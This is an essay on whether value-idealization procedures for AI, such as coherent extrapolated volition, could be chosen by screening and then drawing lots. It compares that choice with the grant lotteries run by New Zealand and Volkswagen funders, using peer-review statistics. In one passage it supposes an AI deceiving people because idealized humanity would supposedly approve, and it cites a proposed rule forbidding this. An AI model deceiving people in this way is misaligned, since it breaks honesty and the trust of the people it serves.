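# Screening followed by a lottery: what research funders' experience shows about choosing a value-idealization procedure for AI

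## Grant lotteries and idealization procedures: the background

In a partial lottery for research grants, reviewers first judge the proposals, and the funder then draws some or all of the winners at random from those the reviewers think good enough. New Zealand began using partial lotteries in 2013, and by early 2025 about a dozen funders had tried some version.

Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that a very capable AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer, and should give less weight to what they happen to want today. But there are many procedures for working out what people would want, and they may give different answers, so somebody would have to choose one. This choice looks similar in outline to the one funders face, and it could perhaps be made the same way, by screening the candidate procedures and then drawing lots among those that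 pass. The obvious worry is that the lottery could select a disastrous procedure. One can reply that screening would already have removed it, but whether that reply holds depends a great deal on how screening works for grants.

### How a grant competition works

A funder issues a call for proposals that lists the kind of work it will fund, the money available and the deadline. Researchers then propose work they have not yet done. The funder sends each proposal to a few experts in the field, who comment on it and score it, and a panel of such experts uses the scores to rank the proposals. The funder then funds proposals in ranked order until the money runs out, at a point called the funding line.

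The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of biomedical research in the United States, runs this process on about 75,000 applications a year, with about 24,000 reviewers and 2,500 panel meetings (Fang and Casadevall, 2016, *Research Funding*). Even so, only two or three members of a typical panel read any one proposal closely. When the NIH designed the system, it funded more than half of all applications. By 2016 some of its institutes were funding about one in ten. At that rate, one low score is often enough to sink a good proposal that could have survived a hostile reviewer when half were funded.

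A partial lottery keeps most of this process. Researchers still write proposals and experts still read them, but the experts judge only whether each proposal is good enough to fund, not whether the ninth is better than the eleventh. The bar is the standard a proposal must meet, the filter is the whole test that applies the bar, and the pool is the set of proposals that pass. The funder then draws the winners at random from the pool.

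On Fang and Casadevall's figures, out of a hundred proposals the top twenty to thirty enter the draw and ten win, so each proposal in the draw has between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance. A proposal that would have come eleventh and got nothing now has a real prospect of funding, but the one that would have come first is no longer certain of it. Many funders dislike this loss of certainty, and in the usual design, as *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) describes it, reviewers fund the best proposals outright, reject the worst and leave only the middle group to chance. Other funders draw lots only to break ties at the funding line. These designs have no settled theory behind them, and *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) calls the current procedures for turning reviews into odds ad hoc.

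### From a letter to the editor to a working scheme

Histories of grant lotteries usually start with the American science journalist Daniel Greenberg. In *Chance and grants*, a one-page piece in *The Lancet*, Greenberg (1998) proposed a lottery because, he argued, luck already played a large part in who won. Giving Evidence's *Some grant decisions should be made at random(!)* (2015) quotes a 1998 American paper, very probably the same piece, which argued that funders had been evading the role of chance and that a lottery would instead "sanctify chance as the determining factor".

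He was not the first. Two weeks before Greenberg's article appeared, the sociologist Ann Oakley published a letter, *Let's have a grant lottery* (Oakley, 1998), responding to someone else's lottery proposal. In it she recalled a scheme she had suggested while on the grants board of Britain's Economic and Social Research Council. After an initial screening, the board would randomly assign proposals to ordinary peer review or a lottery, then compare the two groups on whether the projects finished, how assessors graded the final reports and what the researchers published. This was more an experiment than a policy, since it would have tested whether review did any better than chance once the weak proposals had been removed. She wrote that her colleagues met the idea with "a stunned silence".

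The Health Research Council of New Zealand introduced a lottery for its Explorer Grants in 2013. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) describes the council as the first major government funder to do so. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany and the Swiss National Science Foundation later adopted their own versions. Fang and Casadevall did not publish their full case for a "modified lottery", the best-known argument for the idea, until 2016, and they cited New Zealand as a precedent.

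Fang and Casadevall's case rests on two claims, the first better supported than the second. The first is that panels cannot rank good proposals against one another. When Fang and Casadevall reanalysed NIH grants that panels had scored in the top fifth, the scores predicted later productivity barely better than chance. The second claim is that experts can still weed out proposals that are infeasible or badly conceived. This is plausible, and most scientists would probably agree, but Fang and Casadevall cite no study for it. It is also hard to check, because funders seldom learn what a rejected proposal would have produced. Some uncertainty about this is acceptable in a grant lottery, but anyone using the method for something more dangerous needs the second claim to be true far more than the first.

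### Three ways to idealize

An idealization procedure is a specified way of getting from people's present values to the values they would hold under better conditions, such as more knowledge or longer reflection. The simplest kind takes one person and supplies the missing facts. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so in a perfectly good sense Fred wants box B. Hardly anyone objects to supplying one missing fact like this. Supplying *all* the relevant facts is harder to justify, because a mind able to hold them would be so unlike Fred's that it is unclear why its wishes should count as his.

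In a second kind of procedure, a group of people, or in some versions a great many simulated copies of one person, argue, bargain and vote for a very long time, perhaps thousands of years, and the procedure returns whatever they settle on. Somebody has to decide who may join, how the group counts votes and when the discussion ends, and different rules could lead the same people to a different settlement.

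Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is the third and most ambitious. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI safety, proposed in 2004 that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where those extrapolated wishes agree. The strength and clarity of wishes count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, settled wish among 10 per cent of humanity might offset a weak, confused one among 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. He meant CEV as a starting point that could rewrite itself, so its first use might be to ask humanity what should replace it.

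These procedures could easily give different results for the same person. If a woman is devoted to a small religious community and her faith does not depend on a factual mistake, full information may leave it unchanged. A thousand years of argument with outsiders might erode her faith or convert some of the outsiders. CEV could leave her devotion intact but give it little positive effect on what the AI does, because most of humanity does not share it.

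### Carlsmith's argument

Yudkowsky saw that different starting definitions might lead to different endpoints. In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that this is a general problem for the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of that person would value.

Human beings have conflicting wants, judgments and habits, and idealization is supposed to turn these into something coherent. If a person's values were instead written inside them like a line in a program, one could make the person cleverer and better informed while holding that line fixed, and any procedure that altered it would be faulty. But idealization would then be unnecessary, since one could simply read the line. On this view, a procedure's output is what makes certain values the person's true values, so one cannot test the procedure by asking whether it preserved them. The view also holds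 that there is no independent fact about value to test the procedure against.

Carlsmith considers three other places a standard might come from. The first is the facts, but a person with full information still has to decide how much weight a simple principle deserves against a strong intuition, and no further fact settles that. The second is the person's present opinions about how to reflect, but people are as torn about this as about anything else, and some would gladly endorse a procedure that locked them into self-deception for good. The third is the opinions of the improved person, but this is circular because it depends on which procedure did the improving. The improved person's approval is also weak evidence that the procedure was good, since a victim of brainwashing who now wants nothing but paperclips may sincerely believe the brainwashing revealed the truth.

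The order in which a person hears arguments can by itself change the values she ends up with. Suppose Nadia accepts a new argument unless it clashes with something she already firmly holds, and then firmly holds whatever she accepts. One argument concludes that suffering matters equally wherever it occurs, so favouring one's own family is a prejudice. Another concludes that special ties are the core of a good life, so any principle condemning them must be mistaken. If Nadia hears the first argument first, she becomes impartial and dismisses the second as an excuse for prejudice. If she hears the second first, she becomes a defender of family and community and rejects the first because it condemns special ties. She hears the same arguments and makes no factual error in either case, yet an AI acting for her would spend everything on distant strangers in the first case and not in the second.

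Nadia's rule is cruder than most people's, and her case shows only that order *can* matter. Carlsmith allows that a wide range of procedures might converge. Even if they don't, he thinks nearly all of a person's plausible idealized selves would agree on some things. Presumably none of them would devote the world's resources to eating bricks, for example. But he denies that any one procedure has a privileged claim to settle the questions on which they disagree. *Whose expected value?*, a post on how effective altruists reason about expected value, cites him for much the same conclusion, that there is probably no unique privileged process of reflection.

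### The proposal

This looks a little like the position of a funder with thirty good proposals and money for ten, and it suggests a similar remedy. Whoever has authority over the AI lists idealization procedures and removes the unacceptable ones, using some test of how each procedure works or what it yields. They then choose one of the remaining procedures at random, and the AI applies it to people's present values and acts on the result.

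Carlsmith's essay contains something close to the screening step. He observes that people who cannot agree on the best voting rule may still unanimously reject one under which everybody loses horribly. Yudkowsky comes close to the idea behind the lottery. If several endpoints are stable and satisfactory by their own standards, he is content with any of them, so long as life there is good. Neither proposes a lottery. Carlsmith mentions picking at random among idealized selves only in passing, as one of several methods that raise the original question again (why this method, and why these selves?). Yudkowsky jokes about rolling dice for the random seeds of the AI program and auctioning the dice afterwards. In his actual design, when people's extrapolated wishes are too chaotic to read, the young AI must not guess and should instead call a programmer or shut down.

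The proposal is interesting because of the danger of a catastrophic draw, which would select an idealization procedure whose results would be disastrous and hard to undo if the AI acted on them. A procedure that led to a drab or lopsided world would be a bad draw but not a catastrophic one if the inhabitants could later amend that world. Results that would shock people now are not necessarily disastrous either. Yudkowsky points out that Americans of 1800 would have recoiled from much of the America of 2000, including changes that later generations regard as moral progress. A worse case is a procedure in which everyone who reflects for long enough becomes captivated by some idea. Its output would be stable, and the idealized people would sincerely endorse it, so they would see nothing wrong.

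Grant lotteries have given funders very little experience of this kind of loss. A worthless project normally wastes its own budget while the other winners carry on, and in Fang and Casadevall's scheme the next draw comes four months later. The draw among idealization procedures has one winner, whose results affect everybody, and there may be no second draw.

Nobody appears to have tried or proposed such a lottery in the 2025 and 2026 work on CEV and idealized values, much of which has been moving away from the search for a single idealized endpoint. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a forerunner but does not assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint to extrapolate towards. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) objects to giving an imagined, idealized state authority over the untidy preferences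 people express today. Anyone who accepts that objection will think that no idealization procedure should be eligible for the lottery.

*Position* (2026) comes closer to setting a bar. It proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that even idealized wishes may not override. The floor would, for example, stop an AI following CEV from deceiving people because it had concluded that idealized humanity would approve of a kindly deception. But the floor limits what an AI may do, whichever procedure is in use, and above it the paper defers to a plurality of values without choosing among them by lottery.

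The closest related work that does use chance is *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025). It treats a language model as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt, and examines which voting rule should turn people's preferences into that distribution. The maximal lottery rule sets the odds so that no other set of odds would beat them, on average, in a majority vote. A new random draw selects the answer to each prompt, but the designers choose the voting rule itself, the closest thing in the paper to an idealization procedure, for its properties.

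## Deciding whether chance should enter the choice

Funders and their advisers give five main reasons for drawing lots: reviewers cannot separate the proposals near the funding line, panels are biased or too cautious, ranking proposals finely is costly, applicants with equal claims deserve equal treatment, and a varied set of awards is good for science. Only some of these reasons for using lotteries to award grants also apply to choosing an idealization procedure, and one becomes a reason against the draw.

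### Reviewers who cannot rank

The best evidence concerns the reviewers. *Funding grant proposals for scientific research* (Graves, Barnett and Clarke, 2011) uses the scores that panel members at Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council gave to 2,705 proposals in 2009. The council had 45 panels of seven to thirteen members and funded the 620 proposals (23 per cent) whose average score was above the funding line. To test how far success depended on who sat on the panel, Graves and colleagues drew scores for each proposal at random from those its panel had given, allowing repeats, which imitates a slightly different panel. They did this repeatedly and noted the best and worst rank each proposal reached.

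Of the 620 winners, 59 per cent fell below the funding line at least once. Across all the proposals, 9 per cent won every time, 29 per cent won sometimes and 61 per cent never won. In the least consistent panel, one proposal ranked anywhere from fifth to last.

A single loss was enough to put a winning proposal in the "sometimes" group, so the 59 per cent is not a typical winner's chance of losing. But the method may well understate the disagreement, because the imitation panels reused the scores of people who had sat through the same discussion, usually led by the same two members. Graves and colleagues expected two separate panels to differ more. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites an older competition in which the top-ranked proposal would have missed the cut between 9 and 35 per cent of the time, depending on which pair of reviewers read it.

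Graves and colleagues measured consistency, but a consistent panel can still be wrong. Other researchers have checked panel rankings against what the grants later produced. *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (2015) covers 6,873 cardiovascular grants that one NIH institute funded between 1980 and 2011, and counts the papers that were among the most-cited tenth for their topic and year. The area under the curve, a standard measure of how well a ranking separates successes from failures, was 0.52. This means that a grant that produced such a paper had a 52% chance of being ranked above one that did not, compared with 50% if the ranking were random. Better-ranked grants produced somewhat more top papers, but they also had bigger budgets, and the association disappeared when the researchers counted top papers per million dollars. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive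 of grant productivity* gives a similar figure, 0.54, for the NIH grants that Fang and Casadevall relied on, which were ranked in the top fifth.

These two results look damning, but both come from grants that won. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, argue that such data cannot properly test whether scores predict success. The winners' scores lie in a narrow range, the few winners with worse scores are not a random sample of proposals with such scores, and the institutes negotiate with applicants to fix problems the reviewers found. (Both of them worked at the NIH's own Center for Scientific Review, though the argument does not depend on that.)

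Wang avoided the problem by using 10,625 papers that a computer-science conference had rejected between 2017 and 2024. Rejected papers usually appear somewhere, so one can often count their later citations. Wang compared several ways of choosing a fixed number of them to accept. Over a two-year window, choosing those with the highest average scores produced better-cited papers than a lottery did, whatever number Wang set. Finished papers are probably easier to judge than plans, and this lottery drew from all the rejected papers, with no minimum standard. Still, the result suggests that reviewers' scores are informative across a wide range of quality, and that a funder who draws from too wide a pool loses some of that information.

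People choosing an idealization procedure would have less to go on than any grant panel. No procedure has a track record, and if Carlsmith is right, there may be no fact about which of two reasonable procedures is better. They would therefore be as unable to rank their options as grant reviewers are. But grant reviewers waver mainly over middling proposals and are consistent about the weakest. Of the 2,085 Australian proposals that lost, 80 per cent lost in every imitation panel, so a funder has some idea where its reviewers stop agreeing. Nobody has such figures for idealization procedures, and people who cannot tell which of two procedures is better may be no more able to tell which one is disastrous.

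### Bias and caution

Egger, in *Random selection for science funding*, written while he headed the research council of the Swiss National Science Foundation, warned that low success rates favour applicants who are experienced, well connected and male. The philosopher Louis Larue, in *Funding Research Randomly*, adds that reviewers tend to favour their friends and their own specialities. A draw limits how much these biases affect the decision but doesn't remove them, because reviewers still decide who enters the pool. Larue accepts the remaining bias as an unavoidable part of having any review.

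This reason applies to idealization procedures, and it may be the best of the five. Whoever has authority over the AI has their own values and may be able to guess which procedure would favour those values. A mostly secular committee, for example, might have to choose between giving people full information and having them argue for a thousand years. If the members suspect that the long argument would wear away most religious commitments, they may prefer it for that reason while sincerely believing they prefer it for its thoroughness. If both procedures have passed the filter, tossing a coin prevents that preference from deciding between them.

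The same committee, however, could have left full information off the list. Grant panels have less of this power because researchers write the proposals. With idealization procedures, the people running the draw may also put together the list of candidates, so much of the bias could enter before the draw.

*Mavericks and Lotteries* (2018) compares three early lottery schemes, two in New Zealand and one at the Volkswagen Foundation, all of which aimed to encourage novel ideas. The reasoning is that cautious panels reject unusual projects that might have changed a field. This is a real fault in a funder, but an unusual idealization procedure may be catastrophic, so caution is sensible when choosing one. If a draw gives adventurous procedures better odds than cautious people would, that counts against the draw.

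### Cost, equal treatment and variety

The argument that a lottery saves money is weaker than it sounds, even for grants. Graves and colleagues put the total cost of the 2009 Australian round at about A$48 million. Applicants bore 85 per cent of that, mostly in time spent writing, with a median of 22 working days per proposal among the investigators surveyed. Reviewers and panel members accounted for 9 per cent, and a lottery that replaces the panel's final ranking discussions would save only part of that. Graves and colleagues thought it was probably worth paying for more reviewing. They estimated that panels of eleven would cost about A$18,500, or 3 per cent of an average grant, for each extra proposal they could place clearly above or below the funding line.

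The argument that a lottery saves time and money fails almost completely for idealization procedures, because the stakes would justify years of expert comparison unless a deadline ruled that out. *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution*, a report by Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone on choosing public officials by lot, calls it a "weak" use of a lottery to draw lots because it is quick and cheap. Any other quick and cheap method would do as well, since the randomness contributes nothing.

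Equal treatment is a reason to use a lottery when people have claims to what is being distributed. Larue takes from the philosopher John Broome the principle that a fair distribution satisfies claims in proportion to their strength. If reviewers cannot tell two good proposals apart, then as far as anyone knows the two applicants have equal claims, and giving them equal chances respects that. The philosopher of science Peter Gildenhuys makes a similar but broader argument that lotteries spread the benefits of being a scientist more evenly. An idealization procedure such as CEV has no claims, so leaving it out of a draw does not wrong it.

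The people who would live with the result have claims, but a draw among procedures is a poor way to honour them. Suppose four procedures pass the filter, and three of them would erode the faith of the religious woman described earlier. People like her then have a one in four chance of keeping their faith, whether there are a thousand of them or a billion. Adding a slight variant of the thousand-year argument as a fifth procedure would lower their chance to one in five, though neither they nor their claims have changed.

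Even when the claimants are people, it is not settled that equal claims require a lottery. In *From Choice to Chance?*, Henning imagines a rescuer who can save only one of two people. The rescuer will either toss a coin or save whoever's name is already on a slip of paper. If one person thinks the name is as likely to be hers as the other's, her survival gives her no reason to hope for the coin. Henning concludes that a chance of rescue is not a benefit in its own right, and he doubts that there is any duty to provide one. He does not object to lotteries as a practical way of deciding.

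A funder that draws ten winners from thirty proposals will usually get a variety of projects, which is useful when nobody knows which line of work will succeed. Drawing a single idealization procedure provides no such variety. To get it, several procedures would need a share in the AI's decisions, and that could be arranged without a lottery. Delannoi and colleagues make a similar point about politics, arguing that a body chosen by lot reliably mirrors the population only if it is large, ideally with several hundred members. They know of no case in which people used a lottery alone to fill a single office that was more than ceremonial.

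### When good reasons run out

Peter Stone, a political theorist at Trinity College Dublin, gives a more general account of when a lottery makes sense, which explains why some of the funders' reasons carry over and others do not. People usually choose for reasons, but sometimes their reasons do not single out one option. In *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, Stone (2014) distinguishes four ways to proceed in such cases, which he calls picking, randomizing, deferring and judging, and says that each may suit different circumstances.

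A fair lottery prevents any reason, good or bad, from affecting which option wins. Stone calls this the sanitizing effect. It keeps out favouritism, prejudice and bribery, but also good reasons for preferring one option. According to a review of Stone's book *The Luck of the Draw* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a lottery is therefore the proper method when the bad reasons it keeps out outweigh the good ones.

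Screening first makes that test much easier to pass. Reviewers use their good reasons to screen the applicants, and the remaining differences between the survivors are often ones that shouldn't matter, such as which applicant once worked with a panel member. A lottery keeps those differences from affecting the final choice, whereas they could influence a panel's pick unnoticed, as they did with the secular committee.

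The test assumes that the good reasons have run out. A funder has this year's money to spend and a panel that meets for a few days, so it must act on whatever reasons it has by then, but somebody choosing an idealization procedure might find better reasons by waiting. Stone replies to this kind of hesitation in The Irish Times' *Unthinkable*, saying that people who dismiss lotteries often just assume that a good reason for distinguishing the options must exist, even though nobody has found it. He was talking about college admissions, where he is probably right, since further study is unlikely to show which of two applicants with the same marks deserves the place. His point is much less obvious for idealization procedures, because most of them exist only in outline and comparing them in detail might well turn up a reason to prefer one.

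Another reason to draw lots is political, and grant funders hardly need it. Delannoi and colleagues argue that lots can calm a struggle between rival elites, because no faction can pack a randomly chosen body with its supporters, so none has to fear that another will. They cite Venice, which for five hundred years chose its doge, the head of state, through many alternating rounds of voting and drawing lots. If several governments or companies each wanted their own idealization procedure, they might more readily accept a draw that nobody could rig than an outright win for a rival. This would be a good reason to draw lots even if each party had a firm favourite.

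### A chooser who knows the probabilities

The case for a draw is weaker if the chooser can put a probability on everything that matters. Proposition 2.1 of *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* applies to a funder who sees the review scores, knows how probable every combination of scores and true quality is, and wants the highest expected utility (the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities). For such a funder, some rule that doesn't use chance is always at least as good as any lottery.

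The proof starts with any one set of review scores. Given those scores, each selection the funder could make has an expected utility, and the expected utility of a lottery among the selections is the average of theirs, weighted by the odds. There are only finitely many selections, so one of them has the largest expected utility, and the average can't exceed it. The funder can therefore make that selection outright and lose nothing. The same reasoning applies to every other set of scores, so always making the best selection for the scores in hand is a rule without chance that does at least as well overall as the lottery.

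Suppose three idealization procedures have expected utilities of 10, 8 and 3. An even draw among them has an expected utility of 7, compared with 10 for choosing the first. If all three had an expected utility of 10, the draw would be exactly as good as choosing any one of them.

This does not refute Stone, because the theorem covers only the value of what the funder selects, not the value of a settlement that rivals will accept. It also assumes that the funder acts honestly on the probabilities. It gives no guarantee to a committee that would skew its probabilities towards the procedure it already likes, and such a committee may do better to limit its own discretion. The theorem does rule out the common view that uncertainty about quality is by itself a reason to randomize, since even a very uncertain chooser can have a best bet.

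### A coin for a chooser without probabilities

The paper's own case for randomizing is that funders do not have these probabilities. It describes them as facing Knightian uncertainty, in which the chooser cannot assign probabilities. Statistical models of reviewers' errors have performed badly in practice, and funders rarely learn the true quality of proposals, so they cannot check which model is right. Review scales are also arbitrary, so a proposal that scores 8 is not necessarily worth twice as much as one that scores 4.

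In the paper's method, the funder gives each proposal a range of possible quality rather than probabilities. The range might run from the proposal's lowest review score to its highest. If two ranges overlap, the funder does not know which proposal is better. The funder then sets the odds to fund as many of the best proposals as possible, on average, under the least favourable ranking that the ranges allow. An algorithm called MERIT calculates these odds for large competitions. The idea is clearest with two proposals, A and B, one award and no known ranking.

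If the funder simply chooses one proposal and the other is better, the better proposal has no chance of winning. Tossing a fair coin raises that worst-case chance from zero to one half, whichever proposal is better. Any other odds would make the worst case less favourable than a fair coin does. For example, if A had a 70 per cent chance and B were better, the better proposal would win only 30 per cent of the time.

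Tossing a coin improves an average calculated before the toss, not the worst *actual* result. After the toss, the funder still has one proposal, which may be the worse one, just as it may be without a coin. The average matters to a funder who will run many such competitions, but its value is less clear for somebody who will toss once and live with the outcome.

The argument may also overstate how badly off the chooser is. If nothing favours A over B, it seems natural to treat each as equally likely to be better, and then choosing A also has a half chance of being right, as with Henning's slip of paper. Tossing a coin is an improvement only for someone who won't treat ignorance as even odds. Henning notes that many people prefer known odds to unknown ones, but leaves open whether that preference is rational.

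Choosing an idealization procedure involves Knightian uncertainty at least as much as choosing grants does, because nobody has data to estimate how often a thousand-year debate ends in collective delusion. But the paper's objective counts only how many of the best candidates win, not how bad the others are. That omission is tolerable for grants, but not when one of the candidates might be catastrophic.

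Suppose one of two procedures would lead to a very good world, worth 100, and the other to a catastrophe, worth −1,000, and nobody can tell which is which. Picking either one has a worst-case expected value of −1,000. Choosing by coin toss raises this to −450, but still has a 50% chance of producing the catastrophe.

Now suppose that procedure A is known to lead to a dull but tolerable world, worth 50, while B may lead to either the splendid world or the catastrophe. The chooser still does not know which procedure is better, so a rule based only on rankings still recommends the coin. But choosing A guarantees 50, while the coin has an expected value of −475 if B leads to the catastrophe. Somebody who worries about the worst case should therefore choose A.

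## Forming the pool: how funders set a bar before the draw

In the last example, tossing a coin was dangerous because the catastrophe was still one of the options. Funders try to remove the bad options before they draw, and two have explained in detail how they do it. The Health Research Council of New Zealand runs a fundable-pool lottery, in which every proposal above the bar has the same chance. The Volkswagen Foundation ran a lottery with bypass, in which reviewers funded some proposals directly and a draw decided the rest.

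### New Zealand's Explorer Grant

The council explained in the NZ Herald that it started the Explorer Grant because highly innovative proposals kept failing in its ordinary competitions, where reviewers thought them too risky or unconventional. Each grant is worth NZ$150,000 and lasts up to 24 months. In 2020, Liu and colleagues reported that the scheme accounted for 2 per cent of the council's annual spending.

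The Health Research Council of New Zealand's current rules, in its *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025), require a lead investigator to live and work mainly in New Zealand and to have the support of a host organisation, such as a university. Each person may lead only one application. The council withdraws applications that ignore the required format or fall outside the scheme's scope. The scope excludes, for example, routine audits and studies that merely repeat work done overseas.

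Applicants describe the project in a few pages without naming themselves, their colleagues or their host institution, so that reviewers judge the idea rather than anyone's reputation. Anonymity is hard to maintain in a small country. In a survey by Liu and colleagues, some applicants pointed out that only a few people in New Zealand could have written certain proposals. The council asked reviewers to step aside if they thought they recognised an applicant.

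Three members of a committee of about a dozen then read each application and decide whether it meets three criteria. The research must be potentially transformative, meaning it could overturn existing ideas or open a new field. It must be viable, with a suitable method and a realistic prospect of progress within the term. It must also be likely to advance the health of Māori, New Zealand's indigenous people. The council added this third criterion after the rounds that Liu and colleagues studied. The reviewers do not score or rank the applications. An application enters the pool if a majority agree that it meets all three criteria.

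The council puts the pool in random order and offers grants from the top of the list until the money runs out. Its governing body still has to approve the awards, and in doing so it may consider government priorities and the balance of the council's other investments.

The Health Research Council of New Zealand's *2025 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2024) describe another stage, a committee meeting, which the council dropped for 2026. An application went straight into the pool only if all three reviewers agreed that it met every criterion. If they disagreed, the committee could discuss it at the meeting, after which the three voted again and a majority was enough. Committee members could also "rescue" an application that would otherwise have missed the discussion. Reviewers now vote once, online and without conferring, and an application needs only a majority.

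Under both versions, two reviewers could outvote a third who had doubts, but under the older rules the doubter could explain the problem to the other two before they voted again. Losing that chance may not matter much for a NZ$150,000 grant, but it would matter a great deal if the doubter had noticed that one of the idealization procedures led to disaster.

How to count the votes is also somewhat ambiguous. Suppose one reviewer doubts only that a project is transformative, another doubts only that it is viable, and the third doubts only that it will help Māori health. Each criterion has two votes out of three, so the application passes if the council counts criterion by criterion, as the 2025 rules required. Yet none of the reviewers thinks it meets all three criteria. The 2026 rules require "majority agreement" that an application meets all the criteria, which could mean either a majority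 on each criterion or a majority of reviewers who each think it meets all of them. Anyone setting a bar with several criteria would need to specify which method applies.

### How many proposals reached the draw

Liu and colleagues give the results of the first seven rounds. The percentages in this table follow from their counts.

| Round | Applied | Rejected by reviewers | Entered the pool | Won | Share of applications rejected by reviewers | Share of pool that lost the draw |
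|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 116 | 99 | 17 | 3 | 85% | 82% |
| 2014 | 24 | 18 | 6 | 4 | 75% | 33% |
| 2015 | 45 | 38 | 7 | 4 | 84% | 43% |
| 2016 | 38 | 29 | 9 | 9 | 76% | 0% |
| 2017 | 34 | 21 | 13 | 11 | 62% | 15% |
| 2018 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 83% | 0% |
| 2019 | 77 | 53 | 24 | 15 | 69% | 38% |
| All | 394 | 308 | 86 | 56 | 78% | 35% |

Chance decided little in this scheme, even though it is known as a lottery. Of the 338 applications that won nothing, reviewers rejected 308 and only 30 lost in the draw, almost half of them in the first year. In 2016 and 2018 every proposal that passed screening won funding, so the random order made no difference.

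Figures for later rounds are less complete. The Health Research Council of New Zealand funded 15 proposals in one recent round, according to its *NZ researchers awarded $71.4M to tackle pressing health issues*. In 2026 the University of Otago announced eight winners, and the University of Auckland announced seven in *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas*. None of these announcements gives the number of applications or how many passed, so it is unclear whether dropping the meeting has made it easier to pass.

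### The Volkswagen Foundation's "Experiment!"

The Volkswagen Foundation funded bold research ideas through its "Experiment!" programme from 2013 to 2021, and added a draw in 2017. It offered up to 120,000 euros per project in the natural, engineering and life sciences. Applicants sent an anonymous outline of at most 1,000 words.

*Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, an article by Knoke on the foundation's website, describes the procedure. The foundation's staff first shortlisted 80 to 120 applications that met the programme's criteria. Two members of an outside jury, chosen for their knowledge of the field, assessed each one for scientific merit. The jury then met and picked the best 15 to 20, which the foundation funded directly. Finally, the foundation put all the eligible applications, including the jury's picks, into a lottery drum and drew the same number again.

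Walsweer's *Give Chance a Chance* gives the figures for the first draw. The foundation received 594 applications, and its staff shortlisted 119. The jury removed 34 of these and picked 17 winners from the remaining 85. The foundation put all 85 into the drum and drew 17. The jury had already picked five of those, so the foundation funded 29 projects instead of 34.

This was slightly bad luck, because with 17 favourites among 85 proposals, a draw of 17 will repeat 3.4 of them on average. The foundation could have avoided repeats by leaving the favourites out of the drum, as a lottery with bypass normally would. But including them made the drawn group a random sample of all the proposals above the bar, which is useful to a funder that wants to know whether its jury's picks are better than a random selection.

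The foundation had doubled the number of awards in advance, so the jury could fund as many favourites as before. This presumably made the draw easier for the jury to accept. It also means that the draw added some projects the jury had not picked without displacing any that it had.

One of the 17 direct awards came from a "wild card", which let one expert push through a proposal against the votes of the others. This is a reasonable way to protect unusual ideas when most of them are harmless. With idealization procedures, it would be more useful to let one reviewer block a candidate, since a bad one that got through might cause a catastrophe.

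### Who sets the bar, and what it keeps out

New Zealand's pool contained only 22 per cent of all applications over seven rounds, and the Volkswagen Foundation's contained only 14 per cent in 2017. In New Zealand, expert reviewers did most of the rejecting. At the Volkswagen Foundation, staff removed 475 of the 594 applications after checking whether they suited the programme. An expert jury screened every application that entered the draw, but it rejected only 29 per cent of those it saw.

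The Explorer Grant's reviewers decide only whether a proposal is good enough. The Volkswagen jury made that decision too, but it also chose some winners directly, which is possible when there are 34 awards to give. With only one idealization procedure to select, a direct choice would leave nothing for a lottery to decide. The nearest equivalent would be a rule that the choosers adopt a procedure outright if they all agree it is best, and draw lots otherwise.

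Other funders have held a draw after expert review. Knoke lists the Austrian Science Fund, the Swiss National Science Foundation, which draws lots to break ties, and the German Agency for Transfer and Innovation, which has used a partial lottery for its "Innovation Sprints". Royal Society Te Apārangi's *MBIE Science Whitinga Fellowship funding round statistics* covers a New Zealand fellowship scheme in which applications above an "excellence threshold" entered a ballot.

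Both of the main schemes reject three sorts of proposal. Some are unsuitable, such as an audit submitted to a programme for radical ideas. Others are unworkable, because the method could not answer the question or the team could not finish in time. The rest are weak because the idea isn't new or important enough. A rejected proposal may still be good science. For example, the Explorer Grant turns away work that is only the next step in an established line of research, and its applicants should not submit an idea that is developed enough for one of the council's other grants.

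Neither bar was designed to catch the rare proposal that would do severe harm. Suppose somebody submits the thousand-year debate described earlier to the Explorer Grant's reviewers, and that it would in fact end with everyone captivated by one terrible idea. The proposal is certainly transformative, and it looks viable because the rules of debate are clear and a fast enough computer could finish on time. The applicants sincerely expect it to reveal what people would value after long reflection, so reviewers would probably agree that it was likely to benefit the people concerned, and they could vote unanimously to admit it to the pool.

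The Explorer Grant's definition of transformative research makes this more likely. Such research "may be challenging to accept" and is "likely to be untested and lacking supporting data". The council encourages reviewers to focus on an application's strengths and potential. That suits small grants for strange ideas, but a reviewer trying to screen out catastrophic procedures would have to concentrate on each procedure's weaknesses.

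Funders can be this generous because a failed project usually wastes only its own budget. One of Otago's 2026 winners is making a mouth-ulcer gel from mussel oil. If the gel doesn't work, the council will lose NZ$150,000, though the research will probably still have taught it something about the oil.

Other people also check grants for harm. A winner who plans a clinical trial still needs ethics approval, and the council's 2026 guidelines list that approval as a sample milestone for the first year of a project, after the award. The 2025 guidelines also allowed the council to screen proposals for risks from sensitive technologies, including those with military uses, and to require winners to manage those risks. This screening is the closest the scheme comes to a test for serious harm, but it is separate from the three criteria and depends on knowing beforehand which technologies are dangerous.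 Anyone who copied only the Explorer Grant's bar would omit these other protections.

### When the bar is too low or too high

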